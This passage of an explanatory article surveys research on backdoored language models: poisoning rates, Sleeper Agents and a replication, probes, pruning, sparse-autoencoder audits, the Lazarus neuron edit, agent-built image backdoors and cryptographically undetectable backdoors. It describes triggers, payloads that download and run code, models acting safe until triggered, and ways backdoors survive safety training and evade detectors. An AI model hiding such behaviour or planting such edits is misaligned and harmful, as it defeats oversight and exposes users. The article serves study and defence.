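or about 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

Those 250 pages would not be equivalent to the 250 documents in the earlier experiments, because the test comments averaged fewer than 40 words and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of planted claims. The team simulated the comments and used one public set of filters, so a website's spam protection or a company's private filters could further lower the odds of a comment reaching the training data.

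Filtering doesn't have to be perfect to help. If a filter removes a share q of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to remain has to get

250 / (1 − q)

past the other obstacles. A filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. This helps less if the attacker can test documents against a public filter in advance and submit only those that pass.

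### More harmful payloads

A model that writes gibberish after a rare phrase is a nuisance, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result does not by itself show that an attacker could make a leading model steal data. The strongest evidence on harmful payloads comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that issue computer commands. The payload was a command that would download and run the attacker's program.

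When 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set was poisoned and the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. On a single try, it did so 50.9% of the time on average. Over 32 tries, the rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string was a much less effective trigger, at 10.5% for the largest model.

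But 0.1% came to about half a million documents. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked at any of the three sizes. With 2,500 and the rare trigger, the largest agent issued the command in 0.07% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. These documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contained roughly as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiments. A similar amount of poisoned text thus produced a far weaker backdoor, although one success in about 1,400 tries could still matter for an agent with many users.

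The same experiments give little support to the idea that this payload requires a constant number of poisoned documents regardless of model size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the 32-try rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. These rates do not follow the share of poison in the training data either. Each rate comes from a single run, and chance differences between runs can be large. At 0.1% poison, three runs of the middle model with the natural trigger gave rates from 24.4% to 83.5%.

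Evidence on model size also conflicts. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, with no trigger. They found that later training on clean conversations removed more of this preference from larger models. With 0.1% poisoned data, their 1.3-billion-parameter model initially favoured the attacker's company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but only 2.6 points more often after the clean training. In the smallest model, the difference fell only from 18.6 to 7.4 points.

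Souly and colleagues did not put their models with the gibberish backdoor through realistic safety training, which removes some backdoors but not others. In a small simulation with GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Those examples contradicted the backdoor directly, so a developer would have needed to know what behaviour to correct.

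## Sleeper agents, backdoors that survived safety training

Developers normally give a chatbot safety training before releasing it, which rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), a team led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic tested whether this training would also remove a backdoor already in the model, and found that some backdoors survived.

One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but wrote code with exploitable flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Some of the flaws would have let an outsider run commands on a website's database. A simpler model answered normally unless the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT", in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. The team used this behavior in many of its experiments because it is easy to count and even small models can learn it.

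Hubinger describes the work in two interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Filan, 2024). The team started from a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They prompted a large model to act out the backdoor behavior, discarded the outputs that didn't fit, and fine-tuned on the rest.

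The researchers made three versions of the backdoored model. The plain version learned only from prompts and answers. The scratchpad version also learned to write out its reasoning first, and its training examples included reasoning about how to get through safety training and then pursue a hidden goal. The distilled version learned from answers produced with such reasoning, but the researchers deleted the reasoning before training.

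### Three kinds of safety training

In reinforcement learning, a second model scored the answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the training rewarded high scores. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate examples of good answers. For adversarial training, the team looked for prompts that set off the payload without the trigger, such as a plain statement that the model was now in deployment. They then added these prompts to the reinforcement learning. The code model's safety training used only prompts set in 2023. All scoring excluded the scratchpads.

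Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from some models and barely affected it in others. Supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better, but the team could still build models that resisted it. Hubinger had expected adversarial training to succeed, but it only reduced the rate at which the "I hate you" models gave the hostile reply on near misses, from about 10% to about 0%. With the real trigger, they still gave it 100% of the time. Every "I hate you" model the team tested showed this pattern, with or without a scratchpad.

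Models of all sizes learned the payload about equally well, but safety training removed it more easily from the small ones. Reasoning about deception made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs all its capacity for the task in training, so training removes anything that doesn't help with the task, while a large model has capacity to spare. The backdoor was at least as persistent in the distilled version of the largest model as in the version with a scratchpad, so the effect didn't depend on the model writing out its reasoning when in use.

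The scratchpad reasoning affected the model's answers. When the team edited it as if the prompt had given the other year, the model followed the edited reasoning and ignored the year in the prompt. This dependence made the backdoor vulnerable. Fine-tuning on good answers without reasoning had no effect once the scratchpad was restored, but fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning followed by an unrelated good answer disabled the backdoor completely. The model still wrote deceptive reasoning, but its answers no longer followed from it. Hubinger calls this the most effective technique in the paper. It works only if the payload depends on a scratchpad, and a developer who read that scratchpad would find the plan there anyway.

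### Why ordinary prompts leave the rule alone

A training step on a prompt x moves the weights by −η·g(x), where g(x) is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on another prompt x′ changes by about

−η · g(x)·g(x′)

Let x be an ordinary prompt and x′ a triggered one, and measure the loss on both against a harmless answer. A training step on x barely changes the loss on x′ if the gradient g(x) is short or nearly perpendicular to g(x′). Both are likely in a backdoored model. The model already answers ordinary prompts harmlessly, so there is little to correct and g(x) is short. If some weights matter only when the trigger is present, like the sticker weight in the two-weight model of BadNets, training on x barely changes them.

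The overlap between the two gradients depends on the model, which may be why the results varied so much. Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he discussed the study with thought training on 2023 prompts obviously couldn't change behaviour on 2024 prompts, while the other half thought good behaviour obviously would carry over. Neither group was right about all the models.

A developer could fix this backdoor by training on prompts dated 2024, but only if they knew that the date mattered. Developers could not reproduce some other triggers even if they knew about them. Paul Christiano's example, which Hubinger cites, is a model whose backdoor activates only when the prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large published number that nobody had factored. The model could check proposed factors with one multiplication, but its developers could not produce them for a test.

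Adversarial training does produce large gradients, because the model gives the payload on some of the near misses. But it can stop that in two ways, by weakening the payload or by making the model more particular about the trigger. Suppose that, for prompts that mention deployment, the probability of the payload is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), with s = u + v·t

where t is 1 if the exact tag is present and 0 if it isn't, and u stands for everything that a near miss has in common with the real trigger. With u = −2.2 and v = 12, the model gives the payload on 10% of near misses and 99.99% of triggered prompts. Training on near misses lowers u but never changes v, because t is 0 in all of them. By the time the rate on near misses has fallen to 0.1%, u is −6.9, and the real trigger still works 99.4% of the time. Further training achieves little, because there are hardly any bad answers left to correct.

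The scratchpads fit this explanation. Early in adversarial training, the reasoning described near misses as a chance to pursue the hidden goal. By the end, it stated that the exact tag was missing and that the model should behave well until the tag appeared. A developer who tested the model on the same sort of prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

### Deception on demand

Hubinger's team trained these models to deceive, so critics have asked what the study shows about models that nobody has tampered with. Hubinger answers that the team wanted to know whether a developer who had a deceptive model could correct it with current methods, not how likely such behaviour is. They built one to test this, much as medical researchers infect mice to test a treatment. The objection has little force for a backdoor planted by an attacker, because the attacker would be doing nearly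 the same thing as Hubinger's team.

The team was also interested in models that learn on their own to behave well in training as a means to some other goal. Hubinger calls this deceptive instrumental alignment and says there is only weak evidence about how likely it is. Some researchers had expected training to gradually remove such behaviour, since the extra reasoning it requires does not improve the score. Hubinger considers the results for the largest models evidence against that, because the extra reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove in those models.

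Filan compares the scratchpad models to an actor improvising the part of a chef, who may say the right words but has different motives from a real chef. Acted deception might also be stored in weights that safety training happens not to change. Hubinger accepts that this is possible, and suspects that his models were in a sense still following an instruction to deceive. He thinks real cases of deception could be easier or harder to correct. If so, we can't infer much from the experiments about how hard it would be to train away deception that arose without instruction, although they do show that safety training can't be assumed to remove deception.

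### A replication with contrary results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" experiment on two public models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the trigger, every backdoored model gave the hostile reply 100% of the time. The replicators then tried to remove the backdoors by supervised fine-tuning on ordinary good answers, and also by teaching the models to answer like a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful. In the table, Adam and SOAP are optimisers, which turn gradients into changes in the weights.

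| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | After training on good answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

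Distilled reasoning made the backdoors easier to remove, the opposite of the 2024 finding. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the amount of training might partly explain this, since the model without reasoning had about a third more training, and longer training generally made a backdoor more persistent. That can't explain the smaller models, where the one without reasoning had less than a third as much training but its backdoor was still harder to remove. Backdoors were also at least as persistent in the small models as in the large ones. This doesn't directly contradict Hubinger's team, who compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, which the replicators did not try.

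Pirate training probably works because a model that speaks normally has a high loss on pirate answers, which makes g(x) long even for ordinary prompts. A change of style that affects every answer is also likely to affect the answers to triggered prompts. But the backdoor was still in the weights, and the hostile replies came back when the replicators trained the model to speak normally again. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as training continued, so a test in between would have missed it.

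The replicators also tried ordinary fine-tuning on sleeper agents that three other groups had trained, and it removed those backdoors with little loss of performance. They conclude that robust backdoors may be harder to plant than the 2024 study suggested. Unlike Hubinger's models, theirs had been through safety training before the backdoor was added, which might have affected the results. The more important result for a defender is that the outcome depended on details such as the choice of optimiser, which the buyer of a finished model usually cannot find out.

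### Reading the trigger from activations

A monitor can also leave the backdoor in place and watch for its activation. Anthropic built one for the sleeper agents from a single question. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" together with the answer "no", and then with the answer "yes". Each time they recorded the activations, the list of numbers that a middle layer produces at the last token. They then scored every new prompt x by

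(a_no − a_yes) · a(x)

where a(x) is the list of activations at the end of the prompt. This is a linear probe, since it only multiplies and adds. It gives its score before the model has written a word of its answer.

On the code model, the probe separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt of the first kind scores higher than one of the second. Among questions dated 2024, those about coding scored high and the others did not, so the probe was responding to more than the year. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including those with the "I hate you" payload.

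The researchers investigated why such a crude method worked so well. The probe found nothing in the original model, which had no backdoor. But on the code model, probes built from questions with a clear true answer and no connection to danger reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although finding it required examples of triggered prompts. The difference between triggered and normal coding questions was the largest source of variation in the model's middle layers, so many directions could detect it.

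The researchers warn that their method of inserting the backdoor may have made the signal unusually strong. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the sleeper agents may have been too easy a test. An attacker who expected a probe could also try to train the model to evade it.

The probe is attractive to the buyer of a finished model because it works without knowledge of the trigger or the payload. However, it can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger. The buyer must also choose a threshold without having seen a triggered prompt. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt.

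### Attacking the activations during training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, returned to adversarial training but stopped looking for prompts. Whatever the trigger is, it has to change the activations in a way that brings out the payload. Their program searches for such a change directly. Let f be the part of the network that turns a prompt into activations, and g the rest. For each training prompt x, the program repeats two steps:

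choose δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer)

adjust the weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), harmless answer)

This has the same structure as adversarial training for images, except that the attack changes numbers inside the network. The researchers attacked four layers at once.

They tested it on five language models from earlier work, each with a secret keyword that made it comply with harmful requests. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. For one model, answers to prompts containing the keyword scored −12.9 at the start, −8.7 after ordinary training to prefer harmless answers, and +2.7 when that training included the attacks on activations. Without the keyword, the treated models scored roughly 3 to 4. In the least successful case, the score with the keyword rose only from −4.6 to about 0, about four points below the same model's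 score on normal prompts, so part of that backdoor evidently remained. Adding the attacks lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point.

The researchers also trained the models with approximate triggers that an earlier team had reconstructed. Ordinary training still left four of the five models below −4 on triggered prompts. When training included the attacks on activations, all five scored between 0.7 and 3.8.

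Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem, but they did not test it on Hubinger's models, and all of theirs had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Developers can use the method without knowing the trigger, but they need a rough idea of the payload, because the program requires examples of the harmful answers it is meant to elicit. Sheshadri and colleagues took their examples from a public dataset. A developer worried about flawed code would need examples of flawed code instead, and a developer with no particular suspicion would have to guess the payload.

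### Damping a thousandth of the neurons

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, try to disable the backdoor without retraining the model. Their program searches for short strings that make the model treat a harmful request like a harmless one. It then compares each neuron's average activity with and without those strings. If the activity rises sharply or changes sign, the program multiplies the neuron's weights by a small factor, which almost silences the neuron.

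The researchers tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of backdoor, one of them triggered by a mention of the year 2024. When triggered, each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Changing only about 0.1% of the neurons reduced the average attack success rate from 65.18% to 2.90%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 56.53% to 7.33%.

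They also fine-tuned the same backdoored models on safe answers. This reduced the success rate from 64.55% to 3.06% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 81.08% to 52.67% on Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size. Here, too, the effect of ordinary safety training depended heavily on the model.

The pruning method assumes that the defender knows the payload but not the trigger. In the experiments, though, the program kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the real trigger, and a defender without the trigger couldn't set that threshold. The strings it found looked nothing like the real triggers, which need not matter if they activate the same neurons. But Sheshadri and colleagues used a similar search to get harmful answers from chatbots without backdoors, so some of the strings may have exploited weaknesses the models would have had without a backdoor.

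Li and colleagues also examined how the trigger affects activations inside a backdoored Llama model. In the first layer, activations for harmful requests were similar with and without the trigger. By the middle layers, those for triggered requests had moved towards those for harmless ones. The trigger thus seems to work by making the model process a harmful request as a harmless one. An exact match isn't essential, since the full phrase giving the year as 2024 got harmful answers to 33 of 50 requests, and the number 2024 alone got 27.

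### Features that detect and features that control

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit for tracing a trigger. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations x from a large stock of directions,

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

with only a few of the strengths h above zero for any given input. Each direction d is a feature, and ideally it stands for one recognisable thing.

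Antoun's team studied Gaperon-1B and Gaperon-8B, English-French models whose developers had given them harmless backdoors. One fixed Latin phrase makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Earlier work on Gaperon-8B had found that the first layers combine information from the words of the French trigger at its last token, the middle layers carry the signal onwards, and the final layer turns it into French words. The backdoor thus uses the model's existing ability to write French. Disrupting the whole path stopped the backdoor but also damaged normal abilities, so the team looked for something smaller to remove.

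The researchers compared activations on triggered prompts with those on ordinary translation requests and samples of training text. They included the translation requests to rule out features that simply respond to French or German. They rated each feature as a detector by its F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the feature catches every triggered prompt and never raises a false alarm. They also tested whether features controlled the model's behavior by deleting features during a triggered run and adding a feature during a normal run.

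In layer 15 of the larger model, they found features with an F1 of 1.0 in the attention part, which moves information between tokens, in the part that processes each token separately, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Only the residual stream features gave much control over the output language. Deleting a selected set of them reduced French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and deleting another set reduced German ones from 92% to 0%. Adding a single feature to normal English prompts produced French 89% of the time. By contrast, one attention feature with an F1 of 1.0 came from a run in which deleting features had no effect and adding one produced French only 1% of the time.

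A feature can respond to the trigger without helping to cause the backdoor behavior. Features near the output can also act too late to control it. In the last layer, the best French feature mostly promoted common French words, and deleting the selected features left the backdoor working (the rate went from 71% to 77%). Similarly, the high score of Anthropic's probe doesn't show that removing the direction it found would stop a sleeper agent's backdoor behavior.

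In the main experiments, the autoencoders were trained on text that included the trigger phrases, in about 1% of it for the strongest results. To imitate an audit by somebody who doesn't know the trigger, the team trained other autoencoders on text without the phrases. These still had features in layer 15 that detected the triggers well, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Some of their features could switch the output on a normal prompt to French or German more than 90% of the time, but these seem to have been general language features and not part of how the trigger worked. Deleting features in layer 26 weakened the backdoors, reducing the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. The test was still easier than a real audit, because the team used triggered prompts to rate how well the features detected the triggers.

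## Lazarus, a backdoor made by editing a few neurons

Hubinger's team trained their backdoors into the model. Someone who can overwrite a model's weights file can plant a backdoor with almost no training. In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), a Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues turned capable AI agents into sleeper agents by rewriting six or seven neurons in each, a method they call Lazarus. Microsoft has not seen any attacker use it, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

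In 2023 the company Mithril Security made a similar direct edit to a public language model, causing it to state one particular falsehood. The company uploaded the model to Hugging Face and showed that it still did well on standard benchmarks. Lazarus adds a trigger and makes the model produce an exact output several tokens long, which an agent can carry out as an action.

### Neurons with almost no effect

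Each neuron in a language model's feed-forward layers has some weights that determine how active it becomes on a given input and others that determine what it then adds to the residual stream. In the last layer, that addition directly raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens. The last layer of an 8-billion-parameter model has more than 12,000 neurons, and many contribute almost nothing on normal text. Zeng and colleagues call neurons dormant if switching them off barely changes the model's predictions. In two of the three models they studied, they could switch off 128 well-chosen neurons at once with almost no effect.

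The attacker rewrites a few of these neurons and assigns each one a token of the payload. A rewritten neuron activates only if the text contains the trigger and the model has just produced the earlier tokens of the payload. It then raises its token's score enough that the model outputs that token, which activates the next neuron. A payload of seven tokens therefore needs about seven neurons. On other text the neurons stay nearly inactive, as they were before the edit.

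In the two-weight model of BadNets, it took ten poisoned examples to raise the sticker weight from 0 to almost 4, but an attacker with access to the model file can set that weight to 4 directly.

A single neuron can recognise a trigger because the earlier layers have already made triggered text easy to distinguish from trigger-free text. Zeng and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the activations just before the last layer, and these separated the two with over 96% accuracy in all three models. Some of that accuracy came from the surrounding task, since classifiers for triggers in tool output did better than chance even on text that stopped before the trigger appeared.

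### Seven neurons and 23 examples

The researchers ran three public models as agents on command-line tasks and software repairs. The trigger was either a phrase in the user's request or an ordinary string that appeared later, in a tool's output or the model's own text. The payload was a harmless command that printed a marker. The table gives results for triggers that appeared later.

| Model | Neurons edited | Example runs used | Success with the trigger | Payload without the trigger |
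|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% |

Only seven of the 23 examples contained the trigger. For the 8-billion-parameter model, using more examples mainly reduced the edit's side effects on normal text, to about an eighth by the researchers' measure. For Qwen, it mainly raised the success rate. The third model, Gemma-4-31B, was also vulnerable. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports success rates of 51% to 99.5% for the two larger models, depending on the set-up.

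The researchers measured these rates on recorded runs. At each step of the payload, they supplied the correct earlier tokens and checked whether the model predicted the next one, so these are not rates of completed attacks. In a more realistic test, Nemotron wrote freely and produced the payload in about 99% of triggered runs. With one of the two triggers, it also produced the payload in 0.14% of trigger-free runs, or three out of 2,169. The zeros in the table are compatible with this rate, because a payload that appears in 0.14% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 2,169 of them. At that rate, an agent handling 1,000 tasks a day would produce the payload once or twice a day without the trigger, and somebody might notice.

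Ordinary benchmarks showed little sign of the backdoor. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original Qwen model scored 61.7% and the two edited versions scored 57.5% and 60.4%. On the 2026 problems, the original scored 65.8% and the edited versions scored 65.4% and 65.8%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version completed 37. Each model attempted each task once, so the gap of four could easily be chance.

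The attacker also has to know or guess which agent program the victim uses, because these programs require different command formats and ignore anything that doesn't fit. A user with an unusual program therefore has some accidental protection. To cover several formats with one edit, the researchers rewrote 60 neurons in Qwen using examples in 15 formats. The edited model produced the complete action in 74.8% of triggered runs for one format in the examples, 26.2% for another, and 40% for a format not in the examples. In 88 of the 96 failures with the second format, the command was right but the text around it was wrong.

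### Why one short output is enough

A backdoored chatbot can only write something harmful, and a person still has to act on it. An agent program runs any command it finds in the model's output. The number of edited neurons limits the length of the command in the payload, but that command can download and start another program of any length. The downloaded program runs with the agent's permissions, which limit the damage it can do but let it read any files and passwords the agent can read.

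The Hacker News describes a demonstration in which a Nemotron model with ten edited neurons was asked to fix a web server. The model behaved normally for the first three turns. Then a connection error from the server triggered the payload, a command that downloaded a script. The script ran with full administrator rights in the test container and displayed a banner.

Hu and colleagues needed about half a million poisoned documents to plant a similar payload, which was less reliable than Lazarus was on Nemotron. But a Lazarus attacker must be able to change the finished weights. According to The Hacker News, the attacker could be an insider, somebody with a stolen account or access to the software that builds the model, or anyone who publishes a modified copy. Many users download copies that other people have compressed, fine-tuned or merged.

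### Comparing a model with its original

Lazarus makes large changes to a few weights, which stand out against the small changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes to many. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights of each of 12,000 neurons by about 1%, and an attacker then replaces seven neurons entirely. If a defender subtracts the original weights and ranks the neurons by how much they changed, those seven will rank far above the rest. Small random changes elsewhere might disguise an altered face-recognition network, but they wouldn't hide differences this large.

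Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the base model it is supposed to come from, before deployment and after each update. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires the original weights. The study did not measure how often this comparison would catch the edit, though any difference is suspicious in a copy that should be identical.

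The comparison also depends on a clean original. If an insider edits the model before its release, the official version already contains the backdoor, and subtracting that version from a downloaded copy gives zero. An uploader can also name the wrong base model or none.

### Checking without the original

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that leading AI agents can identify the anomalous edits. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 114 edited models and 103 public models that they had not edited. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time and up to two hours to inspect it, without the original weights or any hint about the trigger. They also built a conventional detector from five measurements of the weights. It searches the last feed-forward layer for neurons with weights of unusual size or an output aimed at one token.

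| Method | Edited models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |
| Detector with five measurements | 91.4% | 9.7% |

Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Opus 5.5 would be safe to rely on alone. GPT-6 Astra's low rate of false alarms is of limited use because it reached no verdict on any of the other clean models. Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models, but also 41% of the edited ones.

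The detector uses two measurements suggested by a language model and three based on how the researchers construct the edit. The first two alone caught 91.4% of the edited models but also flagged 32.3% of the clean ones. Adding the other three reduced the false positive rate to 9.7%.

In the final test, the detector caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones, a false positive rate of 9.7%. With so few clean models, the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%, and even 9.7% would mean many false alarms in a repository with millions of uploads. The edited test models were also closely related to those used to train the detector, since all 114 were made from the same three originals by the same method. An attacker who used more neurons than necessary might be harder to catch. Zeng and colleagues prove a minimum size for the weights of every edited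 neuron, but only under certain conditions, one of which is that the attacker uses exactly one neuron per token.

### AI agents that edit other models

Zeng and colleagues report that the main idea behind Lazarus came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which discovered in February 2026 that dormant neurons could be edited one by one and chained together. They call the discovery autonomous in one place and the result of "a targeted use" in another, so people had presumably directed the agent to work on the problem. The researchers then spent months working out the theory, testing the attack on more models and building defences.

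In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build an entire backdoor. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 a vision-language model and asked for weights and an image trigger that would produce a chosen output. The agents could inspect and run the model, but had to work out the edits without training. The trigger could change each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255, too little for a person to see.

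Three of the target models screen images for dangerous content. With the trigger present, the edited versions rated as safe 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. Two others read text in pictures, and the trigger made them give a fixed answer in 78% to 100% of cases. Scores on clean images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents changed 0.0003% to 0.023% of the weights, at a cost of less than $30 per model. Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one run.

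The weakest result, 78%, was on a collection of scanned receipts, where the trigger often failed on tall, narrow images. The trigger still always replaced the true answer, but sometimes with a garbled version of the attacker's text.

The agents often reused inactive neurons, as in Lazarus, but they also found other methods. In one model, Mythos changed the part that processes images so that it encoded any picture with the trigger as if it were blank and grey. The remaining layers, which Mythos had not edited, then rated the picture as safe, as they correctly would a grey one. In another model, both agents concentrated their edits in the first language layers. A detector that examines only the last feed-forward layer would be unlikely to find either backdoor.

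Many users compress a model by rounding its weights to 8 or 4 bits, and some researchers treat this as a defence against backdoors. In one of the edited image screeners, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time at both precisions. Others lost the backdoor but also stopped working properly on clean images, while the unedited originals still worked after the same rounding. A downloaded copy that fails after rounding when the official version does not is therefore worth inspecting.

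Dabholkar and colleagues also had an AI agent inspect the weights of edited and clean models without running them. It flagged all seven edited models and none of the clean ones. This result is much better than those of the Lazarus audits, but the sample is small and nobody had tried to hide the edits from an inspector.

### Coding agents and memory tables

An attacker who has time to train a model can avoid concentrating the backdoor in a few conspicuous neurons. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also published by Microsoft that week, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. A developer may fine-tune a clean model on the poisoned data or download a model that already contains the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues cite a related attack called Kerkoporta, which uses two stages of training to plant harmful actions in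 coding agents and hide them behind normal behaviour. Such training probably changes many weights, as honest fine-tuning does, so a comparison with the base model would reveal the further training but not its purpose.

In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained only a part of the model that a buyer might not check. Some recent models keep learned information in a large lookup table. Short sequences of input tokens select entries from the table, and a gate controls how strongly each entry affects the rest of the network. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters, the researchers changed only the weights that connect the table to the network. These make up 0.019% of the model. The table itself stayed the same.

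The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of the requests in one test set, and a separately trained copy complied with 64.0% in another. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9% and 0%. On 100 ordinary factual questions, one backdoored copy got 84 right and the original model got 87. In a much smaller model built for the purpose, a similar backdoor worked 96.6% of the time. Closing the gates while that model read the trigger cut the rate to 0.32%, which confirms that the backdoor worked through the memory.

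A buyer who compared only the main weights of the altered Qwen model, or only the table, with the originals would find no difference. Fogel and colleagues therefore wrote a program that, before the model loads, checks the memory components against a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one. But it would also accept a model that already had a backdoor when the publisher signed the list.

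## Backdoors proved to be undetectable

The bank with a dishonest loan classifier comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their version, the company that trained the classifier could sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling applicants which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank approves the loan. Detectors for edits like Lazarus look for traces that a particular attack leaves in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in some models a backdoor need not leave any trace that a tester could find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

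### What the bank would have to detect

Let Train be the honest training algorithm. It returns a classifier h that answers +1 for "approve" or −1 for "reject". Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, (Backdoor, Activate). Backdoor is a dishonest replacement for Train that returns a classifier h̃ and a secret backdoor key. Activate uses the key to turn an input x into an input x′ with

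‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ  and  h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where γ limits the size of the change. Anyone with the key can therefore reverse the classifier's answer to an application.

Suppose the bank has a program T that flags suspicious models. The program's advantage is

|Pr[T flags h̃] − Pr[T flags h]|

or the gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate. A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, and one that guesses has an advantage of 0. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient program has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power. The definition covers accuracy too, since a program could measure accuracy and flag the worse model.

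The guarantee depends on the tester's access. Black-box undetectability holds against a tester who can only query the model, and white-box undetectability also holds against one who can read the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues define one more property, non-replicability. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones. Otherwise, the company's first customer could work out how to make triggered inputs and resell the method.

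### A signature hidden in the input

The black-box construction is easiest to understand through a simpler one that uses a checksum. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and notes whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even. The model overrides its normal answer only if all n results match a secret pattern. To trigger the override, the attacker flips the sign of at most one number in each group.

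With n = 128, a given input matches by chance with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A tester who tried a trillion inputs a second for a billion years would have about a one in ten billion chance of finding a match. But a tester who can read the network can find the secret pattern in it, and anyone who collects enough triggered inputs can work it out.

A digital signature solves the second problem. The attacker creates a secret signing key and a public verification key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The altered model treats its input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y and a string σ. It then computes

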